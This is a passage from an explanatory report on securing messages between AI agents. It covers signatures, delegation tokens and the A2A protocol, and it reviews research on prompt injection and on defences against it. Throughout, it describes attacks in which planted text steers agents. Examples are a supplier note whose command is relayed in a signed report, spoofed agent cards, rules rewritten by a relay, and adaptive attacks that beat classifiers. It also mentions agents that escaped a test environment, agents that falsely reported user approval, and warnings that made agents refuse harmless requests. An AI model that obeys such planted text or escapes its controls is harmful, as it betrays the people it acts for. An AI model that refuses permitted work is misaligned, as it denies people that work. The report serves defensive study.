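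RFC 9421, a 2024 standard from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, defines such signatures for web requests. The sender chooses parts of the request, such as the method, the address and certain headers, writes them out in a fixed format and signs the result. The receiver rebuilds the same text from the request that arrived and checks the signature. This works even if a gateway has added its own headers on the way, because the signature covers only the parts the sender chose. For the same reason, a careless sender can leave the most important part, the body, unprotected, because the signature covers it only if the sender adds a header with the body's hash and signs that header too.

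A signature does not stop an attacker from replaying a signed message, so the sender adds an expiry time and a nonce (a value used only once) and signs both with the rest of the message. The receiver records the nonces it has accepted and rejects any message that reuses one.

### Tokens for delegated work

So far the audit agent can establish that the summarising agent sent a message, but it may also need to establish who that agent is acting for. Companies usually handle this with OAuth, a standard for giving a program limited access without sharing the user's password. An authorisation server, typically the company's login service, issues an access token that grants certain rights for a limited time.

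Many access tokens are signed web tokens, which contain statements such as who issued the token, which user it concerns, which service may accept it and when it expires, followed by the issuer's signature. The receiving service can check the signature without contacting the issuer. A valid signature proves that the issuer made those statements, but not that the sender is the party they describe, because most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. Two standards tie a token to a key, so that the sender must prove it holds the key whenever it uses the token. One uses mutual TLS, and the other, DPoP, uses a small signed statement sent with each request.

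Token exchange, an IETF standard from 2020, covers delegation. Suppose the purchasing manager has asked the summarising agent for a report, and the agent needs the audit agent's help. The summarising agent sends the manager's token and its own to the authorisation server, which returns a new token naming the manager as the subject and the summarising agent as the acting party. The server can restrict this token to use with the audit agent and give it fewer rights than the original. If the audit agent delegates further, it exchanges the token again, and the next token names the audit agent as the acting party, with the summarising agent recorded one level below.

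The last receiver can therefore see the whole chain, but the standard requires it to base access decisions only on the token's main statements and the agent now acting. Earlier agents are listed only for information. The standard also has no field for the task, so designers who want to limit a token to one audit have to add their own.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
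|---|---|---|
| Shared secret (API key) | The sender knows the secret | Anyone who sees a request can copy it |
| HMAC | Someone with the shared key produced this exact message | The receiver could have produced it; replay |
| Mutual TLS | Each end of the connection holds the key for its certificate | Where a message came from after it leaves the connection |
| OAuth access token | An authorisation server granted these rights | Theft, unless the token is tied to a key |
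| Token exchange | This agent is acting for this user | Which task, unless designers add a field |
| Signed web token | The issuer made these statements | Whether the sender is the party they describe |
| HTTP message signature | The key's holder signed the listed parts of the request | Any part not on the list |
| Ed25519 signature on each message | The key's holder signed this exact message | Who owns the key; replay |
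| Workload identity | The platform recognised the running program | Agents that share a program; rewritten instructions |
| Decentralised identifier | The sender controls the identifier's key | Who is behind the identifier |

### One signed report, checked step by step

A company can combine several of these methods in one message. Suppose the summarising agent's harness sends the audit agent a report with these fields.

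| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender and key ID | Summarising agent, key 41 |
| Recipient | Audit agent |
| Task | 318, a check of the March deliveries |
| Issued, expires | 09:00, 09:05 |
| Nonce | A long random number |
| Content | The report |
| Delegation token | Signed by the company's login service. User: purchasing manager. Acting agent: summarising agent. Task: 318. Right: to request a check of delivery figures |
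| Signature | Made with key 41 over all the fields above |

The audit agent's harness makes five checks in ordinary code before it lets the model see the report.

1. It looks up key 41 in its own list and confirms that the key belongs to the summarising agent and is still valid. It never accepts a key that arrives with the message.
2. It verifies the signature over all the fields.
3. It confirms that the audit agent is the recipient and that the time is between 09:00 and 09:05.
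4. It confirms that it has not seen the nonce before, and records it.
5. It verifies the login service's signature on the token. It then compares the token's acting agent with the sender, and the token's task with the task that the audit agent has open, and confirms that the token covers the request.

Now suppose four forged messages arrive. In the first, an outsider uses the summarising agent's name but signs with their own key, key 99. In the second, someone with access to the message queue has changed 400 valves to 40. The third is an exact copy of the genuine report, resent at 09:03. In the fourth, an attacker who controls the summarising agent and its key asks the audit agent to delete invoices, using a token from task 317, in which the manager allowed some deletions.

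| Check | Outsider's own key | Changed figure | Copy at 09:03 | Token from task 317 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key | Rejects | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Signature | – | Rejects | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Recipient and time | – | – | Passes | Passes |
| 4. Nonce | – | – | Rejects | Passes |
| 5. Token | – | – | – | Rejects |

The third check rejects none of these four, but it would reject the copy if it arrived at 09:06. It also lets the harness delete each nonce once the message expires, which keeps the list short. The check works only if the two machines' clocks agree reasonably well.

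The harness should also verify a message's signature before it records the nonce. Otherwise, an attacker who saw the genuine report in the queue could quickly send rubbish with the same nonce, and the harness would then reject the real report as a repeat.

A thief who has both key 41 and the current token passes all five checks until either the key or the token expires. A genuine report that repeats a stranger's command also passes them, and the next section covers that case.

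Products that sign messages don't always cover all these fields. According to AI Era's *A2A Protocol*, an anonymous wiki page, the security tool Oktsec gives every agent an Ed25519 key pair and signs the sender, recipient, content and timestamp. A receiver could catch repeated messages by remembering recent signatures, but none of the signed fields listed ties a message to a task.

### What A2A asks agents to prove

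A2A leaves most of this work to other standards. An early version of its documentation, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. A2A messages contain no user or client identity, so the receiving server identifies the caller from the web request that delivers the message, usually from a token in the request's headers. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's article from August 2026, describes the same arrangement for the current major version. A server can therefore make something like the fifth check above when a request arrives, but a message it stores or forwards has no signature of its own unless the developers add one.

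A client reads the other agent's Agent Card to learn where to send requests and how to log in. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the card is self-asserted. Whoever runs the agent writes it, and A2A has no procedure for checking the skills it advertises.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a developer guide from the foundation that now hosts the protocol, describes two attacks on agent cards. In one, the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their tasks to the attacker. In the other, the attacker puts a prompt injection into the card's descriptions, which the client's model reads when it chooses an agent.

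Publishers can sign their cards to prevent tampering. The publisher first converts the card to a standard form, because two programs may write the same card with different field order or spacing, which would change the hash. It then signs that form and attaches the signature, the key's ID and, in Ghumare's example, a web address where clients can download the key. The client converts the card the same way and checks the signature.

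An attacker can exploit the download address by writing a false card, signing it with a new key and including the address of that key. A client that checks the card with that key will find the signature valid. Doug's objection applies here too, because the stranger again chooses what counts as proof. To avoid this, the client needs its own list of trusted publishers and keys, as in the first check of the worked example.

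Signing is also optional. Developers using AG2, a toolkit for building agents, have to switch on signing at one end and verification at the other, according to its documentation page *card signing*. The gateway article advises clients to verify signatures when they are present. A client that does only this will still accept a false card if the forger removes the signature, so it should refuse unsigned cards from any agent it expects to sign.

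Sources differ on what a signed card proves. In a post about its support for A2A v1.0, Microsoft (2026) presents card signatures as a way to verify identity. Ghumare writes that signing protects the card's integrity but does not establish identity, and that clients must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Ghumare's account is safer for developers to follow, because a signature identifies the publisher only to a client that already knows whose key it is.

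A2A's logins cover one hop at a time. If a user logs in to agent A, and A passes the task to agent B, B can verify that A is calling, but the protocol gives it no information about the user. This is adequate while every agent acts on its own authority, but not when an agent far down the chain needs the user's permission.

A2A lets an agent pause a task and mark it as requiring authorisation. Ghumare explains that the previous agent in the chain can answer the request, refuse it, or pause its own task and pass the request up the chain. The credentials should then travel outside the A2A messages, over a channel that the requesting agent controls, because every agent along the chain could read credentials sent inside the messages. Pausing the task does not grant authorisation, and agents must not assume that a credential from one pause covers later requests in the same task.

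A2A specifies how an agent asks for authority that it lacks, but not who should decide or on what information. AGNTCY, which develops an identity system for agents, wants to fill this gap. Its *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) slightly overstates the gap by claiming that A2A does not specify what happens when an agent needs authority that it lacks. AGNTCY illustrates the gap with the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example fits poorly because those agents got out by exploiting a software flaw, so a better way of asking for authority would not have stopped them.

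### How *A2ABREAK* searched the specification

Lotfi and colleagues examined the text of the A2A specification, version 1.0.0, for attacks that would work even if all parties followed every requirement and recommendation and used every optional safeguard, including signed cards. They counted an attack as a vulnerability only if it violated a security goal in the specification and no rule prevented it.

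The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to break the specification into 929 short formal statements, 283 of which described how an interaction moves from one state to another. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, used these to build a map of the protocol with 37 states, such as a task waiting for authorisation, and 76 transitions between them. Opus then searched the map for missing checks, and a further step tested whether the specification ruled out each candidate attack. People reviewed the results between stages, and three of the researchers judged the final candidates by hand.

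Five searches produced 17 candidates. The automated step rejected one, and the researchers then threw out four more and a duplicate, which left 11 vulnerabilities. The precision of 73.3% is these 11 divided by the 15 distinct candidates that had passed the automated step. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of real vulnerabilities that a method finds, and the reported score works out only if recall is 100%:

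$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 0.733\times 1}{0.733+1}\approx 0.846$$

Nobody has a complete list of A2A's vulnerabilities, so this recall can only mean that the automated step discarded no genuine candidates. The searches may well have missed some attacks. In a test on 14 other protocols, the map-building method recovered 210 of 297 known transitions, or about 71%.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 was given only the specification and asked for attacks. It proposed nine in two runs, and the verification step rejected them all, mostly because existing rules already prohibited a step in the attack. The full method had five searches rather than two, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference in results. One complete pass cost about $41, so other researchers could repeat the work cheaply when the specification changes.

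### Three of the eleven findings

A2A lets an agent keep a conversation's history under a context ID, so that later tasks can draw on it. Suppose two suppliers' agents talk to the company's ordering agent. If the second supplier's agent learns the first one's context ID, it can start a task in that conversation. The ordering agent may then draw on the first supplier's prices when it answers, and anything the intruder writes will influence later replies to the first supplier. The specification requires servers to check who may see a task, but according to Lotfi and colleagues it has no such rule for contexts.

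The attacker must already know the ID, and a long random one would be hard to guess. The finding is that a server can comply fully with A2A and still be insecure, but a careful server can refuse the attacker without breaking any rule. Ghumare's guide, which reflects the specification as of mid-August 2026, describes the access rule for tasks but none for contexts. This is consistent with the finding but doesn't confirm it, because a guide can leave rules out.

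The second attack uses the one-hop login. A user asks agent A for something, A passes the task to agent B, which an attacker controls, and B passes it to agent C. Agent C needs access to an outside service and pauses its task. The authorisation request travels back to the user, who sees it coming from A. The protocol gives the user no way to learn that C made the request or that B is in between. The service that issues the credential also lacks this information, so neither can make an informed decision. If the credential passes through B, B can keep it and reuse it.

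The rule about sending credentials outside the A2A messages seems to answer the last point only if someone knows that C is the right destination, since a credential sent straight to C never reaches B. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the rule can't be enforced along a chain because the protocol never identifies the agent that first asked. Agent B could presumably name its own channel for the credential. So this finding still holds when compared with Ghumare's account, although stealing the credential takes more than reading passing messages.

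One proposal is to include in the request a signed record of the user and every agent in the chain, for example through token exchange. The credential should also work only for a named service and only with its holder's key, so that another agent could not use a copy.

The third finding is that a correctly signed card does not prove that an agent has the skills it advertises. For example, a malicious agent publishes a correctly signed card that claims expertise in customs compliance. The company's agent chooses it on that basis, logs in properly and sends it confidential invoices. The malicious agent keeps the invoices and returns an invented result. Ghumare's guide likewise describes a skill in A2A as only a set of names, tags and examples. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that independent organisations could vouch for particular skills, and that clients should take those organisations' keys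 from their own settings, never from an address in the card. They acknowledge that this endorsement would not cover what the agent does when it runs.

The other findings include clients that keep receiving updates after losing access, and a loop in which agents wait for one another indefinitely, similar to the one Malla and Siby provoked with a malicious website.

Lotfi and colleagues checked the three main findings with formal models, in which software searches systematically for a sequence of steps that breaks a security rule. The software found such a sequence in each model despite A2A's existing protections, and adding the proposed fix removed it. This confirms the logic of the attacks, but the paper does not report any attacks on running A2A agents and leaves a testbed for reproducing the findings to future work. The researchers reported the context and identity findings to the A2A project,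 whose steering committee has replied and is working with them on the specification. According to AGNTCY, a minor update, version 1.0.1, followed in May 2026, after the version they analysed.

### Agent identity at NIST and the IETF

Finished standards, including mutual TLS, token exchange and HTTP message signatures, already provide much of the groundwork for agent identity. Standards specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities. NIST has also asked the public for information on agent security. Nguyen and colleagues responded with a list of threats in nine categories, one of which is identity and provenance.

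At the IETF, the WIMSE working group has been developing standards since 2024 for identity among programs that run across several systems. These standards are for software in general, which includes an agent's harness. Proposals specifically about agents have appeared as Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless renewed. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft from February, would turn the Agent Card into a signed web token that lets an agent reveal only selected parts. A supplier's agent could then show a stranger how to log in without listing everything it can do. That version was due to expire on 1 September 2026.

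## What can still go wrong when every message is correctly signed?

The command planted in the stranger's delivery note can get past all five checks in the signed report example. The summarising agent writes a report that recommends the command, and its harness signs the report. The audit agent's harness finds nothing wrong and passes the report to the model with the command still in it.

The harness signs a message after the model has written it, so signing cannot fix earlier errors. A signed report can give a false figure because the supplier lied about the valves, omit the purchasing manager's instruction to ignore provisional counts, or recommend a command that nobody should run. The recipient could catch the false figure by checking the warehouse log, but would need the manager's original request to find the missing instruction, and would have to know what the command would do to judge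 it.

Payment systems have the same gap. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, records what the user authorised in a chain of signed "mandates". *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) points out that AP2 and similar systems authenticate the parties and protect the documents but do not inspect what the merchant writes. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper's attack, text in a product description leads the agent to make a purchase that the user never intended, and every signature is valid.

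### Three ways to hand over the same rules

Chen and colleagues measured how much signing reduces the danger. They wrote artificial company requests about IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. Each request asked a team of agents to choose values for three settings, subject to two mandatory rules and some preferences. In one request, the preferences are to switch on administrator rights and a supplier's network connection. The first rule requires a security review for administrator rights, and the second requires the connection to be off whenever the review is on. An agent that never learns the second rule can switch on all three settings.

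The work passes through these steps:

1. An orchestrator, the only agent that sees the request, writes a handoff.
2. A relay delivers the handoff to two workers and a merger.
3. Each worker proposes values for its own settings.
4. The merger combines the proposals into a decision.
5. In some versions, a checker tests the decision. If it finds a violation, the merger gets one more attempt, and the system does nothing if that fails too.

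The orchestrator made the handoff in one of three main ways. It wrote free text, filled in a structured form, or wrote a requirement manifest, which quotes each rule word for word and adds a formula that ordinary code can test. With a manifest, the harness drops any rule whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the remaining list. Code at the receiving end verifies the signature and later tests the merger's decision against each formula.

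The researchers also tried an unsigned list, a structured form with a language model as checker, and a signed list built from the correct answers. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to run all six versions on 48 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke a rule in the original request.

| Condition | Free text | Structured form | Unsigned list | Signed list |
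|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 62.5% | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay rewrites a rule | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| False tool result tells a worker that a rule has changed | 75.0% | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False tool result tells the merger that a rule is only advice | 60.4% | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with the structured form to 9.0% with the signed list. But signing itself helped only when the relay rewrote a rule. Without a signature, the code tested the decision against the forged rule and usually approved it. Any change to a signed list always invalidates the signature, so the 0% follows from the design. In the other rows, the improvement came from testing decisions in code, and most of it also appeared when there was no attacker.

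The system also became safer mainly by refusing to act. Without an attack, the structured form and the signed list each produced a correct decision in 43.8% of runs, and the signed list did nothing in another 39.6%. When the relay rewrote a rule, the signed list completed no tasks. So someone who can alter messages in the purchasing department's queue could still stop an audit, though they could no longer steer it.

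The high error rates without an attack partly reflect a weak model. Chen and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on 36 tasks with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. With the structured form and no attack, these models broke a rule in only 2.8% and 8.3% of runs. With the signed list, the figures were 11.1% and 16.7%, though the researchers did not test whether these increases could be chance. They attribute the increase in gpt-oss-20b to rules that the orchestrator wrote down wrongly and the code then enforced. Signing still eliminated unsafe decisions when the relay rewrote a rule. So for a model that already follows instructions well, the only reason to use signed lists is to protect against tampering.

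### One line before the signature

The relay attacked the list after the harness had signed it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added one hostile line to the request before the orchestrator read it. The line withdrew a rule, reworded it or was an instruction to leave it out. The table again shows unsafe decisions.

| Model | Signed list, no attack | Signed list, added line | Structured form, added line |
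|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 79.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 72.2% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

In every unsafe decision with a signed list, the signature was valid but the list was already wrong when the harness signed it. The check on quotations did not help, because the hostile line was part of the request that the orchestrator received.

The signed and unsigned lists in this experiment had the same contents because both came from the same orchestrator output. The only difference was that later prompts included the signature's characters when the list was signed. gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 80.6% of runs with the unsigned list and 63.9% with the signed one. A gap of 17 percentage points can therefore appear without any difference in protection, which is a reason not to read much into the smaller gaps in this study.

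Like the orchestrator, the summarising agent decides what goes into the text that its harness signs. It is more exposed, though, because its job is to read documents written entirely by strangers, whereas the orchestrator read a genuine request with one hostile line in it.

### Can a harness refuse to sign a bad list?

Chen and colleagues propose a gate, a set of checks in ordinary code that runs after the list is written and before it is signed. Each rule in the list must have a quotation from the request that contains a word such as "must" or "only". The gate also searches the request for sentences that state an obligation, and blocks signing if the list leaves one out. They were able to test it on recorded runs because the gate either passes a list unchanged or stops the run.

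The gate stopped every unsafe decision that the hostile line had caused in the three models. It also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. But of the 22 ordinary requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would have ended in an unsafe decision and 11 would have failed or been abandoned anyway. The gate therefore prevented only 4 correct decisions with Qwen3-8B, and none with gemma-4-12b.

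The perfect blocking rate is a best case, because the hostile lines came from three fixed templates and the researchers took some of the gate's word lists from those templates. An attacker might get through by avoiding the listed words, or by getting the orchestrator to quote a rule correctly but change a number in its formula. The second attack could work because the gate does not check numbers that are valid values for a setting. The researchers also tested no flagship models, and their rules were simple enough to write as formulas, which many company rules are not.

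The gate would also need changes before it could help with the delivery note. All the hostile lines were meant to remove or weaken a rule, and the search for missing obligations caught every one. The delivery note instead adds an obligation. If it says that the reviewer "must" run a command, the same search would flag any list that left the command out. The harness would have to distinguish the manager's sentences from a supplier's. The gate has a check for this, but it made no difference in the experiment, where the search for missing obligations was enough.

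### Sending the same message by several routes

Signatures require someone to issue, store and replace keys. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect altered messages without keys, intended for agents whose messages pass through outside gateways that could alter them.

The sender uses an odd number of routes, such as different gateways or network providers. With $k=2t+1$ routes, $t+1$ carry the whole message and its hash, and the other $t$ carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if more than half of the routes deliver the same hash. With five routes, three carry the message and its hash and two carry only the hash, and the receiver gets the right message even if an attacker controls two of the routes.

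The hash involves no secret, so an attacker who changes the message can compute a new one. The protection depends entirely on most of the routes being uncompromised. If all five routes belong to one provider, an attacker who breaks into that provider controls them all. Splitting them two, two and one among three providers protects against a break-in at any one of them, as long as the three don't depend on the same infrastructure.

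Lun and colleagues tested the method against their own version of the Agent-in-the-Middle attack on messages in transit. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in every coding task on AutoGen. With five routes, it never succeeded when the attacker controlled one or two, but always did when the attacker controlled three or more. The researchers acknowledge that this result follows from the design. All their routes ran on one shared system, so the tests show that the program works but not that a company could find routes that fail independently.

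Where agents already have keys, Lun and colleagues recommend signatures, which reveal tampering even when a message travels by a single route. Neither signatures nor comparing hashes across routes helps if the sender has written something harmful. A summarising agent that repeats a planted command would send it five times, and all five hashes would match.

### Code checkers and language-model checkers

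A company could also ask a second language model to review each message or decision. Chen and colleagues compared such a reviewer with their code on the same runs. In 61 runs with false tool results, the merger's first decision broke a rule in the original request. The code flagged 78.7% of these decisions and the language model flagged 59.0%. The code's false-alarm rate was also about 43 percentage points lower on 28 decisions that obeyed every rule.

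The code missed about a fifth of the bad decisions because it can only enforce the list it is given. With a list built from the correct answers, no unsafe decision got through. The comparison favours code because the researchers chose rules that a formula can express. A better prompt or a stronger model might narrow the gap. The other two models produced too few bad decisions (4 and 11) to confirm the gap.

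Both kinds of checker need a copy of the rules that an attacker cannot alter, because neither is much use once the rules have been changed. When the relay rewrote a rule in the structured form, the system with a language-model checker still made unsafe decisions in 52.1% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 83.3% with gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% with gemma-4-12b. The code checker did badly with an unsigned list for the same reason.

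Lun and colleagues also tried a language model as a judge of messages. It stopped nearly all the attacks in their main tests. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen, but up to 44.2% of them in a toolkit called CAMEL. In a separate test with MetaGPT, it used 35 times as many tokens as the system without a defence. Chen and colleagues' reviewer increased token use by only about half, so the increase depends heavily on how often the system calls the checker and how much the checker has to read.

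Comparing hashes is exact and takes little compute, but it can only detect that a message has changed. The judge is a language model that reads the content, so it might notice a suspicious command in a report that nobody has altered.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) makes a similar comparison for an attacker who controls a relay between an agent and its model's provider and rewrites the tool calls in the model's replies. A monitor that inspects the changes catches only some of them and needs tuning for each code repository. If the provider signs the tool calls, the agent's software rejects every substitution, but the signatures do not cover free-form prose, which makes up most of an audit report.

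### A refund request that carries its own evidence

The sender of a correctly signed message may not be trustworthy. For example, an agent can report that a person approved a refund when nobody did. In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) addresses this problem with a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, which requires the evidence for a claim to come from someone other than the agent making it.

The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, which holds the keys, decides which calls to allow, and records them in a log that the agent cannot edit. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result. When the agent makes a claim in a message, it attaches the supporting log records. The service combines the hashes of all the records into one signed hash. To show that a log of $n$ records contains a particular record, the agent needs only $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ further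 hashes, or 20 for a million records.

In Ghosh's example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. Agent A has already asked for permission to request refunds of up to $200 on that order for one hour. The service asked a person named Alice to approve these terms, and she did. It recorded the agent's call, the service's question to Alice and her answer. Agent A attaches the permission and the three records to its request, and the service signs the message.

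After the usual checks for a forged, misdirected or repeated message, agent B's software confirms that the records are in the log and refer to one another, and that the refund falls within Alice's terms. Each claim then counts as proven, unproven or failed. Small changes to the request alter the outcome:

| Change to the request | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | The records prove Alice's approval, and it covers this refund |
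| A adds that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accept as unproven | B has only A's word for the tests |
| A changes the hash of one record | Reject | The hash no longer matches the record |
| A asks for $500 | Reject | Alice's limit was $200 |
| A tries to send the message as B | The service refuses to sign | It signs only in the name of the agent that is asking |

All three records are necessary because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. An agent could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve it, then cite her approval as permission for the refund. An early draft of the protocol allowed this. A later draft still let a receiver act on Alice's approval of a $5 refund when the message asked for $50. Ghosh added the check on what an approval covers after a test exposed the mistake.

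### How many false claims did it catch?

Ghosh built 926 messages from real tool calls, test runs and approvals, 712 of which contained a lie. A receiver that checked only the sender's signature accepted 643 of the lies (90.3%). Proof-Carrying Messages accepted 10 (1.4%), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. In all ten accepted lies, the evidence was real but out of date. For example, a sender cited a passing test run after someone had changed the code and the tests had failed.

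These figures probably overstate how well the protocol works. Ghosh chose the types of lie, and an earlier version of the protocol accepted 23 of 687. He then fixed the problems this revealed, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The 1.4% therefore comes largely from lies that the protocol's designer had already seen. The 90.3% is high because a signature check is not designed to catch false claims.

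The protocol also moves trust to the service that keeps the log. Someone who steals the service's key can forge messages, permissions and records. The programs that run tools must also report results accurately, since a false result would count as proof.

### What the records can prove about a summary

Proof-Carrying Messages supports only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that a connection reached a certain host, and that a program wrote a file with certain contents. These claims give the audit agent some useful evidence about a report from the summarising agent, but leave out most of what it needs.

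| What the audit agent wants to know | Can the message prove it? |
|---|---|
| The purchasing manager approved this request | Yes, if the approval covers its exact terms |
| The summarising agent connected to a supplier's server | Yes, if something other than the agent recorded the connection |
| The report matches a file the agent wrote | Yes, if a trusted program wrote the file for the agent |
| The report agrees with the supplier's documents | No, there is no such claim |
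| The report leaves nothing important out | No, the sender chooses which records to attach |
| The recommended command is safe | No, there is no such claim |

A new kind of claim needs an exact test that gives every receiver the same answer. It is hard to see how a test could do that for the faithfulness of a summary, because a good summary leaves things out and changes the wording. Even a claim that can be proven may be out of date. If the agent wrote a file on Tuesday saying that 400 valves had arrived, and a recount on Thursday found 380, its records would still prove that it wrote the file. The receiver can limit this problem by refusing old evidence.

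The protocol would help most against invented approvals. In the experiments on summarising, coding agents ran a stranger's command because their summaries wrongly recorded that the user had approved it. Under the protocol, such a claim would be proven only if the log contained the user's answer.

The stranger's delivery note contains no claim of approval, though. The summarising agent can put the planted command in the free text of its message, which the service signs but nothing checks. If the message contains no unproven claims and the request is otherwise valid, the audit agent's software will accept it.

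## How can a message inform the audit agent without commanding it?

The audit agent needs the suppliers' figures but should not follow commands from the suppliers, and a valid signature does not show whether a report contains commands. The company can warn the model about such commands, screen reports for them, use a message format that cannot contain them, or have the harness refuse any action that depends on untrusted text. These methods are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

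### Warning agents about one another

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message meant to make the laboratory's robot cause an explosion. Agents often passed the instruction on in their own words, much as the summarising agent does with the delivery note.

The researchers tried four defences. Two were instructions in every agent's prompt. The passive version was to beware of suspicious messages, and the active version was also to work against their spread. The other two, which the researchers call vaccines, were false memories of an unrelated malicious request. In the passive version the agent remembered refusing the request, and in the active version it also remembered warning its colleagues.

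The experiment included 36 simulations of each defence with each of five models. A separate test measured how often agents followed harmless but unusual instructions. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
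| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions prevented about half of the explosions, but they also made agents refuse many harmless requests. The later of two GPT-4o versions had no explosions with either instruction, but it followed only 26.1% of harmless requests with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one, down from 91.7%. An audit agent this suspicious would be hard to use, since part of its job is to look into unusual figures. With GPT-3.5, explosions were more common when agents had been warned, although this could be chance with so few runs.

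On average, the vaccines did not measurably reduce cooperation. But following odd instructions is only a rough measure of how well agents work together, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. The attacker also used a fixed set of 12 messages and did not adapt them to the defences.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adjust their text to each one. The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. The table shows the results for several defences against prompt injection.

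| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks out the trusted text in the model's context | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | 71% |

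Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. A low success rate on a standard list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a similar result from Zhan and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks beat each of eight defences more than half the time.

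The attackers had advantages that a stranger writing delivery notes might lack. In the classifier tests, for example, they could see how confident the classifier was and try again. But only Model Armor is proprietary, so a patient stranger could practise on a copy of one of the other classifiers. In an attack competition, more than 500 participants together succeeded in every scenario, often with limited feedback.

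Many of the successful attack texts looked harmless out of context, so a classifier could catch them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary text. A handling note at the end of a delivery note would look similarly harmless. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. A company could reasonably screen its reports with a classifier, as long as nothing important depends on the screening.

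### A report with no room for a command

The company can also replace the written report with a form. The summarising agent's model fills in three fields, and the audit agent's harness rejects any message that does not fit them.

| Field | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Claim type | Delivered quantity, invoiced quantity or returned quantity |
| File identifier | A number that the company's own system gave to one of the documents in this audit |
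| Number | A whole number from 0 to 9,999 |

The report on the valves becomes "delivered quantity, file 2207, 400". Code in the audit agent's harness runs one predefined check for each claim type. For a delivered quantity, it finds the order under which the company filed document 2207, counts the deliveries in the warehouse log and compares the total with 400. No model writes the command, so the delivery note can't change it. The code should look up the file identifier in a list and never paste it into a command, because a false identifier could then do the same damage as the rigged invoice number.

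*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for an agent that collects a month's invoices. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly classified as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

Fixed fields also limit how much a stranger can convey. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank types of answer by the amount of information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a limited number of bits, and free text has no limit. If the audit covers 500 documents, there are 3 × 500 × 10,000 ways to fill in the form, so one form carries at most

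$$\log_2(15{,}000{,}000)\approx 23.8\text{ bits}$$

A comment of 200 ordinary keyboard characters can carry about 1,300 bits. A low limit doesn't protect against harm if one of the permitted values starts something dangerous, so the designer also has to make sure all three checks are harmless.

Suppose somebody adds a comment field to the form because suppliers' counts are sometimes provisional. The summarising agent can copy the stranger's command into it. If the audit agent's model reads the comment before deciding what to run, the company has the original problem again, however strict the other fields are. A date field that accepts any text has the same flaw. It would be safer to add a yes-or-no field for provisional counts and a recount date that the harness checks.

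The same rule can protect an agent's memory. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a July 2025 article from the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a weather system that can store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preferred unit.

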